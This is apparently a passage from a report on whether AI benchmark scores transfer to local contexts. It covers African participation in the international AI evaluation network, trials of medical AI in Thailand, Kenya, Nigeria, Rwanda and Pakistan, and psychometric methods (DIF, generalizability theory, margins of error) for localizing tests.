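Projects in which Africans controlled only the design were at most partly independent. Neither of the two highly independent projects needed a very large budget. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, used about 20 hours on powerful graphics processors for its speech recognition study, and a foundation grant paid for it. The other project, by South African universities, used the universities' own computers and paid cloud services.

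Hardware costs don't always explain why researchers are limited to collecting data. A study led from Barcelona used fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. The paper credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images, but none of them with designing the study or analysing the results.

### Kenya's two roles

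Kenya took part in both of the network's 2025 exercises. In the first, its institute annotated the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis. In the second, it also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools that agents would use. Singapore ran these tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions.

Kenya had therefore moved from judging responses to writing part of the test, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in either exercise. The institutes of France, South Korea and Australia, which also contributed substantially to the second exercise's design without leading it, all ran models.

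The researchers also compared all ten member institutes across these two exercises and a pilot in November 2024. Singapore and the United Kingdom led and ran models in all three. Canada, like Kenya, had no recorded model runs, so national wealth can't fully explain who did what.

Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and have direct access to the models. They also recommend that participants be able to publish separately and keep using the tools they helped build. Otherwise, they argue, more access could just mean that more countries take part in tests that others control.

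A government could also legally require better service in its languages. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 countries and finds that governments recognize the need for AI in local languages but don't require developers to provide it.

### How strong the argument is

Adan and colleagues rely on published documents, which may leave out work by less prominent participants. They acknowledge this, and also that Kenya or Canada may have chosen not to run models. They classify Japan as a contributor with no recorded model runs, but Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), lists Japan as a leader of the agent exercise alongside Singapore and the United Kingdom. If the department is right, an institute could lead an exercise without running the models, contrary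 to the pattern Adan and colleagues describe.

The framework also builds part of its conclusion into its definitions. It defines independence partly as the ability to run and repeat tests, so evaluators without infrastructure can hardly score well on it, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. Their term for Kenya's position, "extractive collaboration", also seems too strong for what the records show. Under the same rules, the term would also apply to Canada, though few people would say Singapore is extracting from Canada.

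Kenya may also have had more freedom after the first exercise than this label suggests. Both models were open-weight, and Vij and colleagues put the datasets and metrics on Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit. A team in Nairobi could probably repeat the Kiswahili test and change the scoring without Singapore's help, though computing power and staff would be constraints. One of the agents in the second exercise, however, was a closed model.

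The link between control and grading errors is even weaker. Adan and colleagues observe that the graders in the agent exercise did worst on the languages of participants with the least control, but note that they can't establish a cause from the records. In the first exercise, disagreement was highest for Japanese, even though Japan was a co-leader, and among the lowest for Kiswahili. A shortage of training data would be a simpler explanation for the trouble with Telugu and Kiswahili in the second exercise.

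Central control also makes results easier to compare. If Kenya and South Korea each ran a model with different settings and scored it by different rules, nobody could tell whether a gap between the Kiswahili and Korean results came from the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders whenever they compare outputs. But several institutes can share the work and still get comparable results if they apply the same rules. In the first exercise, Japan and Australia ran their own tests with nearly the same set-up as Singapore.

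Local control doesn't guarantee a valid test, either. The African research community Masakhane led the design of a benchmark called Uhura, but built it by translating two English-language tests. Kenya's fraud tasks are its own, but there are only ten, so one changed verdict moves the pass rate by ten percentage points. Native speakers don't always agree on what is harmful. In the first exercise, four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases, and some reviewers changed their minds when they reread a response.

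Local experts may also overlook harms to people with little influence in their own society. The list that IMDA gave its experts included disability and sexual orientation, but neither made the top three in any of the nine countries. The experts may have seen other problems as more urgent, but a test based only on their votes would have left out both categories, just as an answer key chosen by majority vote can leave out a minority's views.

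It isn't always clear which place counts as local. The Cantonese prompts used Hong Kong's language and cultural references, but the annotator judged the responses from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test copyright infringement with T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse under Canadian copyright law.

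## What happened when tested systems were used elsewhere

A test score predicts results in practice only if the test resembles the work and people act on the system's output. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared AI systems with local staff.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In the 2010s, Google trained an image-recognition system to detect it in photographs of the eye. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk et al., 2018) tested the system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. A panel of international retina specialists set the reference grades. The system's rate of missed disease was 23 percentage points lower than that of human graders, and its rate of false alarms was 2 points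 higher.

The photographs came from the right country, but the study included only "gradable" ones, so it couldn't show how often a busy clinic would produce a photograph the system could use.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. The nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, and the clinics told those patients to come back another day. Slow internet connections also delayed results, because the system processed images remotely. One nurse complained that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

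Rejections can matter more than diagnostic accuracy. If a system rejects 20% of images and correctly grades 95% of the rest, it gives a correct result for only 76% of all images (0.80 × 0.95).

Poor lighting and slow connections are failures of equipment and workflow rather than expert judgement. The rejections are harder to classify, because Google's developers chose the quality threshold and nurses thought that some of the rejected images showed no disease. A specialist can sometimes reach a decision from an imperfect photograph and the patient's history, but a test that uses only gradable images does not measure that skill. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes how the company changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed ungradable images before anyone referred the patient.

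The system performed well on live patients. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between 2018 and 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, compared with 93.5% for the regional retina specialists who checked its work. It detected 91.4% of the patients with such disease, while the specialists detected 84.8%. But 31.5% of all patients needed a referral, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight, so specialists still had a lot of work.

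The system was also much faster, and could return a result in about ten minutes. Beede and colleagues describe how nurses used to email normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, then typically waited another week or two for an answer.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. In January 2025, Penda gave some of them a tool called AI Consult, which sends their notes to GPT-4o at several points during a visit. The tool shows a green tick for no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red warning for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning before continuing.

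Test scores gave little idea of how much GPT-4o would help clinicians. Its usefulness depends partly on how many mistakes they make without it, so its lower score on African medical exams than on American ones doesn't necessarily mean it would be less useful in Nairobi than in Boston.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 15 clinics, where Penda randomly gave half the clinicians access to the tool. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

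Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper also reports that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. These figures imply that, by the panel's standards, about 57% of visits without the tool had a treatment error, compared with about 49% of visits with it. Diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%.

Patients' own reports differed much less between the groups. About a week after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That gap could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Most of the errors the panel found evidently didn't stop patients from feeling better within a week. Many common illnesses clear up whatever the treatment, and some mistakes, such as missing high blood pressure, may not cause harm until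 years later.

Patients' behaviour is also an imperfect check on quality. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some may have been pleased to get the drugs they wanted.

### Local adaptation and coaching

Penda had worked hard to adapt the tool to its clinics. Its staff gave GPT-4o local guideline summaries, information about diseases in Kenya and Penda's own procedures. They also stopped it from recommending tests that the clinics couldn't do. Even so, some clinicians asked for better coverage of Kenyan guidelines on conditions such as meningitis and heart attacks.

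For the first month, clinicians had training but no follow-up coaching. Penda found that they often ignored the red warnings, so it appointed colleagues to help them and showed each clinician how often they left serious warnings unresolved.

| Reduction in errors | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

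The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The reductions in the first month could be due to chance, while those in the later period are unlikely to be. But the intervals for the two periods overlap, so the benefit of coaching is uncertain. During the first month, Penda also improved the instructions to the model and fixed a fault that had slowed its responses, and clinicians had time to get used to the tool. No group in the study used an unadapted version of the tool, so the results can't show how much the Kenyan material contributed.

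Some of the improvement may have been in the notes more than in the care, because the panel saw only the notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians, which is a good reason to want an independent trial.

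### Better notes, similar outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began at Penda four days after the first study ended. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

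Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, but the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but the trial doesn't establish one.

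Experts who reviewed the notes from a sample of 2,000 visits were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the clinician had the tool. As in the first study, the notes improved more clearly than the patients' health did.

Several factors could explain this gap. The failure rate was only 2%, so even a perfect tool could have prevented at most 20 failures per 1,000 patients. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so they may have made fewer serious mistakes than staff at other clinics. Some officers in the control group may also have used AI Consult in the earlier study and kept habits they learned from it.

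Clinicians didn't always act on the advice either. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

Rare but important benefits may also not show up in the average. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinical officer heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credited AI Consult with helping her catch a congenital defect. She said she would have missed it "on any other day". One clinician's account can't show how often this happens, and the trial was too small to measure it either. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

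The tool cost about four cents per patient to run. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group, but the trial found no improvement in whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotic.

### Doctors who read the notes and doctors who saw the patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether expert ratings of notes agree with the judgement of someone who has examined the patient. Their study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, covered 660 patient visits at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, examined each patient and wrote a plan, which they could revise after receiving feedback from a language model. For safety, nobody used the original or revised plan to treat the patient. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the patient separately, then later rated both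 plans without knowing which was which.

The health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases in response to the model's feedback, and after 95% of visits they said that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed medicine, but they included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

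Academic doctors from the same city reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients. They were much more impressed.

| Plans with an error, same 59 patients | Before AI feedback | After AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors who read the notes | 63% | 48% |
| Physicians who examined the patients | 93% | 90% |

The change in the second row could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues picked these patients partly because the physicians saw serious problems in their original plans, so the error rates are not typical. But unfamiliarity with Nigerian medicine can't explain the difference between the two groups of doctors, because both worked in Kano and judged the same plans.

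The academic doctors and the physicians seem to have disagreed mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors gave more credit for the extra care the model recommended. They may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known from talking to the patients that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to work. The study doesn't show which group was right.

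Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on either group's opinion. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They didn't find significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. The physicians were also an imperfect standard. About 11% of the patients tested for anaemia had it, and the physicians hadn't ordered a test for most of those who did.

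The model performed poorly partly because it had only the health worker's notes, which left out some relevant information. Its advice improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded, but the health workers' plans would still have been far from the physicians'. An exam question usually supplies all the relevant symptoms, so it doesn't test whether someone asks the right questions.

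### Advice for health workers in Rwanda

Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, built a test from questions that 101 Rwandan community health workers recorded about typical patients. Five language models answered the questions, as did Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses, who served as the human baseline. Experts then scored the answers to a sample of 506 questions on 11 measures, including how well each answer fitted the local context.

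All five models beat the clinicians. The best, Google's Gemini 2, scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners on a five-point scale. Four of the models also answered questions in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, and scored an average of 0.15 points lower but still beat the clinicians. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, which tested models on cases from Kenya, cites the two countries' results as evidence that leading models can work well in frontline African healthcare.

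This test matches the intended users much better than an American licensing exam does, but it still tests written answers. The evaluators seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured responses. Clinicians' answers did well at avoiding irrelevant material and worst at including everything important, but a health worker treating a sick child might prefer their shorter answers.

The questions were also cleaner than those a live service would receive. Nurses threw out 21% of the recordings because they were inaudible, incomplete or badly organized, and language specialists corrected the transcripts of the rest. As with the gradable photographs in Thailand, the test left out about a fifth of the material. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to use recordings of real consultations in two Rwandan districts, which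 would be a harder and more informative test.

### Two trials with different results

Doctors in Pakistan benefited much more from an AI assistant than American doctors did in a similar trial. In Pakistan, 58 physicians worked through diagnostic cases with either GPT-4o or ordinary online resources, according to LUMS, a university in Lahore where several of the researchers work. All had first received 20 hours of training in using AI and recognizing its mistakes. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes remote and in-person test sessions, so this was not a trial of live care. In the American trial, Goh and colleagues tested 50 physicians, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

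| Diagnostic reasoning score | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, GPT-4o | 43% | 71% |
| United States, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% |

The table shows that the same kind of help can add 28 points in one group and almost nothing in another. The figures don't show that American doctors are better, because the Pakistani ones are means, the American ones are medians, and the two trials may have used different cases and marking standards.

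The Pakistani doctors' lower starting score left them more room to improve, but that can't fully explain their larger gain. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the American cases, so the American doctors could also have gained a lot from it. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions. Training may have helped the Pakistani doctors avoid this, but the trial can't show whether it did because the control group received the same training. A fair test would give the model to trained and untrained doctors working on the same cases.

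### What people would otherwise get

A benchmark usually compares a model with an expert, but many patients can't see an expert. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes, or one for every 22,500. The Rwandan general practitioners were answering as part of an imaginary advice service, so without the model, a real health worker might have to decide alone.

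In an invented example, specialists give the right advice 90% of the time, local health workers 55% and a model 75%. If only one patient in ten can see a specialist and the rest see health workers, patients get the right advice 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 55 = 58.5% of the time on average. The model would improve the advice for nine patients out of ten, even though it is clearly worse than a specialist. Replacing the specialist with the model would make the advice worse for the tenth.

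A poor fit between a benchmark and a country therefore doesn't settle whether a system will help there. GPT-4o did worse on African exam questions than on American ones, but it seems to have reduced errors in Nairobi, where clinicians made many without it. Google's eye-screening system has also spread well beyond the clinics where it first had problems. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that it has screened more than 200,000 patients, including people in rural India. That figure shows that clinics found a way to use the system, but not how many people kept their sight.

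Clinics with no doctor have the most to gain from a model's good advice, but its mistakes are also more dangerous there. A specialist may notice bad advice that a health worker with less training misses. In Kano, health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and they were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

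The local alternative to a model can also change. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomized trial by Okeke in which adding one physician to a public clinic in Nigeria significantly improved care and patient outcomes. A health ministry that compares a model only with its current staff could overlook the option of adding doctors. Doctors cost far more than a language model, but the Nigerian trial found that adding one improved patients' health, which the Penda trial didn't establish for AI Consult.

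Similar reasoning applies to legal advice. A tenant in Sydney who can't afford a lawyer may have to either ask a chatbot or guess, so the high rate of legal hallucinations for Sydney doesn't prove that the chatbot would leave the tenant worse off. But it could if the tenant trusts a wrong answer instead of calling a free advice line.

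## How to test whether a score carries over

A hospital can check whether a benchmark score applies to its work without rebuilding the benchmark. It needs a few local experts, the questions with their answer keys, and a record of how each model answered each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing these records, which let outsiders check whether individual questions work as intended.

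### Checking a claim step by step

The hospital should start with a narrow description of its target population, such as "questions that nurses at our district hospitals ask in English about outpatients" rather than "African healthcare". It should then collect a sample of real questions, remove the patients' details, sort the questions by topic and match the benchmark's items to them. It needs the real questions because it can't tell which topics the benchmark leaves out by looking at the benchmark alone.

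Next, at least two local experts independently classify each item as having the same answer locally, having a different answer, or being irrelevant there. If the test uses rubrics, they classify each criterion separately. Their instructions should mention laws and treatment guidelines as well as customs and place names, because Global MMLU's annotators had no label for answers that change with a guideline. If possible, the experts shouldn't know who wrote each version, a precaution Hisada and colleagues took with their reviewers in Japan.

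The hospital then grades the same answers with both the original key and the local key, and regrades some unchanged items to see how often the grader gives a different result. It then weights the results by how often each type of question comes up in its own work.

In an invented example, hospitals in Ghana test two models on a 500-item benchmark written mainly by American doctors. To make a local test, they add "in Ghana" to the questions and write new items on topics the benchmark leaves out.

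| Local experts' verdict | Benchmark items | Share of hospitals' questions | Model A, original test | Model A, local test | Model B, original test | Model B, local test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 400 | 50% | 88% | 88% | 86% | 86% |
| Different answer | 60 | 30% | 85% | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Irrelevant | 40 | 0% | 70% | | 65% | |
| Missing from the benchmark | 0 | 20% | | 65% | | 70% |
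| Overall | 500 | 100% | 86% | 75% | 83% | 78% |

Model A matched the original key on 51 of the 60 items whose answers differ in Ghana. If each question has only one correct option, its answers can match the local key on at most nine of those items. The score therefore depends heavily on the key, but a low local score wouldn't show that the model is ignorant of Ghanaian practice, since the original questions didn't specify a country. When the questions specify Ghana, model A gets 36 of the 60 right.

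Its overall local score is 0.5 × 88 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 65 = 75%. Before the hospitals wrote the new items, they could only place the score between 62% and 82%, because a fifth of their questions had no counterpart in the benchmark.

Score levels and rankings need to be reported separately. Model A's score is 11 points lower on the local test and model B's is 5 points lower, which puts B ahead. A hospital needs the ranking to choose between the two, and the score levels to decide whether to use any model. Rankings can stay stable even when scores change a lot, as happened on some criteria in the Japanese version of HealthBench.

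### Differential item functioning

Educational testers have a statistical method for finding questions that don't carry over. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. The groups must have equal ability because a group that knows less medicine will do worse on most medical questions, even if the questions are fair.

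One way to match people on ability is to compare those with similar scores on the rest of the test. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (1986) describes a method that does this with simple tables, one for each band of scores:

odds ratio = sum of (A × D / N) / sum of (B × C / N)

A and B are the numbers of people in the first group who got the item right and wrong, C and D are the same counts for the second group, and N is the total number of people in the band. Suppose one band has 50 American and 50 Ghanaian doctors. On a question about the first drug to prescribe, 40 of the Americans and 25 of the Ghanaians choose the keyed answer. The ratio for that band is (40 × 25 / 100) / (10 × 25 / 100) = 4, so the Americans' odds of a correct answer are four times as high. A ratio near 1 would mean no DIF.

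A high ratio is a reason to review a question, but it doesn't prove that the question is biased. Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* describes DIF as necessary but not sufficient for an item to be biased. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) used language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 school test items. Many of the words linked to DIF belonged to minor topics the test was meant to cover. In the drug example, only someone who knows both countries' guidelines can tell whether the Ghanaian doctors made a mistake or followed a different standard.

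DIF can also miss a problem that affects the whole test. If American assumptions made every question harder for Ghanaian doctors by the same amount, their total scores would fall. They would then be matched with weaker American doctors, and no single item would look unusual.

### DIF between languages

Applied to AI, the two "groups" can be the same models answering in two languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, did this with about 100 models on translated versions of a school mathematics test (MGSM) and Global MMLU. They used the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory:

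chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model may be worse at everything in Telugu, so a raw rise in difficulty proves little about one question. Dhar and colleagues therefore chose "anchor" items, the quarter of the test whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, and used them to correct for the general change:

DIF = change in the item's difficulty − average change for the anchor items

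If translation makes the anchors 0.5 units harder and one question 2 units harder, that question's DIF is 1.5. A model that should have had a 50% chance of answering it correctly would instead have about an 18% chance.

Dhar and colleagues traced the instability to specific questions rather than to whole languages. In the mathematics test, some questions kept nearly the same difficulty rank in all 11 languages, while others moved across almost the whole ranking. Local knowledge can't explain such shifts in mathematics, so poor translations or the models' uneven language skills are more likely causes, especially since all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. Stronger models might show fewer of these shifts.

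### When the test takers are a few related models

These methods come from exams with thousands of test takers, but a hospital may be choosing between only three models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 sets of conditions based on six benchmarks. The estimation tools that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable results about items and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed.

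Models are also related to each other. Several may come from one developer or build on the same base model, and they may share mistakes. A standard correction for groups of equal size is:

effective number = number of models / (1 + (models per family − 1) × correlation within families)

Eighteen models in six families of three would count as only nine if the correlation were 0.5.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, dealt with the overlap by splitting thousands of models into two halves by owner. They used one half to find questions that favoured particular families, such as Llama or Qwen, after allowing for ability, an effect called differential item functioning (DIF). Then they scored the other half on the questions with the least DIF, weighting those questions to keep the original mix of subjects and difficulty.

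The overall rankings hardly changed, but many models with similar scores swapped places. On MMLU-Pro, 47.1% of model pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other reversed order, compared with only 18.5% under random sets of questions with the same length and mix. Three of the other four benchmarks showed a similar excess, and one showed none. A one-point lead on a benchmark can therefore depend heavily on which questions it includes.

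A hospital with three models can't copy this analysis, but it can score the same model answer with two keys, which keeps ability exactly equal. Exam boards have to match people on ability instead, because nobody can sit an exam as both an American and a Ghanaian doctor. Even one model is enough to find criteria that score the same answer differently, although the hospital will miss those that the model's answers never trigger.

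DIF analysis between models can also miss errors in the answer key. If every model has learned the American guideline and the key follows it, no model will look disadvantaged. The statistics can't replace local experts, who may see at once that the key is wrong for their country.

### Generalizability theory

While DIF concerns single questions, generalizability theory is about how far a whole score would change if the testers had used other questions, graders or regions. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain how it splits the variance in scores into separate parts. When people answer questions that raters mark, the parts are:

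total variance = people + items + raters + (people × items) + (people × raters) + (items × raters) + residual

The multiplication signs stand for interactions. A large people × raters part means that raters disagree about who did well, even after accounting for some raters being stricter overall.

For AI, models replace people and regions become another source of variance. A simplified version for comparing models, with V for variance and the smaller interactions in the last term, is:

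relative error = V(model × region) / regions + V(model × item) / items + V(model × grader) / graders + V(residual) / (items × graders)

The level of a score is also subject to error from a region's questions being harder for every model, or a grader being strict with all of them:

absolute error = relative error + V(region) / regions + V(item) / items + V(grader) / graders

These extra terms cancel out when models take the same test, so a ranking can be much more reliable than the scores behind it. The generalizability coefficient summarizes the reliability of a ranking on a scale from 0 to 1:

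coefficient = V(model) / (V(model) + relative error)

The next example is also invented. Scores are percentages, and the answer key is fixed, so no graders are needed. The variances are 36 for models, 16 for model × region and 900 for model × item.

| Design | Relative error | Coefficient | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items from one region | 16 + 9 = 25 | 0.59 | 13.9 points |
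| 900 items from one region | 16 + 1 = 17 | 0.68 | 11.4 points |
| 100 items from four regions | 4 + 9 = 13 | 0.73 | 10.0 points |

The last column is 1.96 × √(2 × relative error), roughly the smallest gap between two models that would be significant at the 95% level. For a claim about regions in general, 100 items from four regions are better than 900 from one. Even an unlimited number of items from one region couldn't raise the coefficient above 36 / (36 + 16) = 0.69.

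The hospitals in Ghana don't need to cover four regions if they test in Ghana and make claims only about Ghana. The region is then what Lee and Harris call a fixed facet, and a model's particular strength there is part of what the hospitals want to measure. The coefficient rises because the claim is narrower. A developer that says its model works "worldwide" has to treat regions as a sample and test in several.

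### Graders and where to spend money

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found the same kind of ceiling for graders. The study analysed 350,000 judgements by language models, many of them on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. With a single grader drawn from a pool of nine models, the coefficient for MT-Bench would reach only 0.60, even with unlimited questions. Restricting the pool to six current models raised the ceiling to 0.80, so a reliability figure means little unless readers know which graders it covers. Similarly, a panel of doctors from one medical school might look very reliable simply because the organizers left out doctors who would have disagreed.

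Anand also recommends reporting the smallest detectable difference before the coefficient. Unlike the coefficient, the smallest detectable difference doesn't depend on how much the models vary, which is hard to estimate from a few dozen models.

A small pilot can show whether to pay for more questions or more graders. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the three model graders and their interactions accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score on a safety benchmark. On MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions need no grader, the questions accounted for about 80%. Using three graders and three versions of the prompt on the safety benchmark cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of the usual single run. A full design at 120 times the cost reduced it by only a further 5%.

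Adding graders doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* points out that a reliability analysis can miss a grader's consistent bias. Ten American cardiologists could agree perfectly on a criterion that is wrong for Ghana. The panel can detect this error only if it includes people who practise there.

### How many items a local test needs

For the simple average of a test, NIST divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of items to get the standard error. With independent pass-or-fail items, the 95% margin of error is:

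margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / items)

At 70% accuracy, a 79-item test has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 79)). Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 323 items (1.96² × 0.21 / 0.05²). Because halving the margin takes about four times as many items, a hospital should work out how much precision its decision requires before it pays anyone to write questions.

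The calculation applies separately to each group of items. In the Ghanaian example, only 60 of the benchmark's 500 items have a different local answer, so model A's score of 60% on those items has a margin of about 12 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 369 such items.

Reweighting can't make up for missing items either. In the earlier example, the customer worked mainly outside the benchmark's home region, but only a tenth of the items came from other regions, which would be 32 out of 323. The benchmark score of 89% would have a margin of error of about 3 points, but the reweighted score of 68% would have one of about 13.

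Criteria in the same rubric aren't independent, since a response that misses the diagnosis will probably fail several of them. The Japanese version of HealthBench has 1,022 criteria but only 79 conversations, and the margin of error depends much more on the number of conversations. Running a model on the same 79 conversations ten times averages out the model's inconsistency, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which conversations were chosen.

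Comparing two answer keys is easier because both grade the same answers. Suppose switching to a local key changes 10% of verdicts from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. With 79 answers, the 6-point gain has a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with about 14 points for two separate sets of 79 questions.

### What to disclose about the experts

Outsiders can repeat these checks only if they know where the questions and verdicts came from. For an expert-level claim, a report should give:

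- the number of experts who wrote questions, checked keys, graded answers and took the test, and how many did more than one of these
- where they trained, where they practise and in which specialty
- how the organizers recruited and paid them
- the share of items or criteria from each country's experts
- the law, guideline or other source behind each answer, with its date
- how often experts disagreed before anyone settled the key
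- whether they had seen models' answers when they settled it

Nayeem and Rafiei include several of these in a short checklist for benchmark authors. The checklist also has a field for intended users, which their audit found were poorly documented.

Publishing full details about experts can identify them. If a country has four paediatric cardiologists, a table listing one woman who trained in London and now works in the capital would probably identify her. Colleagues could then work out who wrote a question about abortion or judged a response about police violence. Organizers can publish each characteristic separately and combine small categories, but this would group countries with few experts under "other", and those are the countries where readers most need the information. An independent body could hold the full records and confirm a summary, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests for sensitive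 safety tests. Experts who want public credit should be able to have it.

Small pools of experts cause other problems. The only two specialists in a field may have trained under the same professor, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They may also have little time to spare from their patients, and if each spends five minutes on each of 500 items, they need about 83 hours in total. A hospital could save much of this time by having general doctors sort the items first. The specialists would then review only the items that look doubtful and a random sample of the rest, to find out what the general doctors missed.

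Publishing the questions and answers helps outside researchers, but the material can then end up in future models' training data. A reasonable compromise is to publish a label and a result for every item, along with the text of some items, and to share the full set with researchers who agree to keep it private. Anyone could then reweight the scores, but the public could not check the hidden answer keys.

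### Local tests, localized tests and a shared core

Countries can write their own tests, localize an existing one, or combine a shared core with local modules.

| Approach | Comparison between countries | Fit with local work |
|---|---|---|
| Fully local test | Weak, because the questions differ | Potentially the best |
| Localized test | Partial, because the cases match but some answers and standards differ | Good on the topics the original covers |
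| Shared core with local modules | Good on the core, weak on the modules | Depends on the modules |

All three allow a fair comparison of models within one country, which may be all a local buyer needs. For comparisons between two countries, doctors in each country could take the local test. Their scores would show whether one test is harder, provided the two panels have similar experience and work under similar conditions.

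Localization takes less work than starting again and keeps much of what the original authors wrote. But it also keeps their choice of topics, so a disease they never considered will still be missing. Scores before and after localization also aren't directly comparable, because reviewers tend to fix ordinary mistakes along the way. For this reason, Hisada and colleagues warn against comparing their Japanese scores with the English ones.

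A shared core with local modules seems the best choice for a developer that sells one model in many countries. The core would contain questions that experts everywhere answer the same way, such as how a drug affects the kidneys, and each module would cover local guidelines, medicines and services. DIF can help test whether the core works the same way in each language. Dhar and colleagues found that the difficulty ranking of questions was more stable across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, so a core should be easier to build in those two fields.

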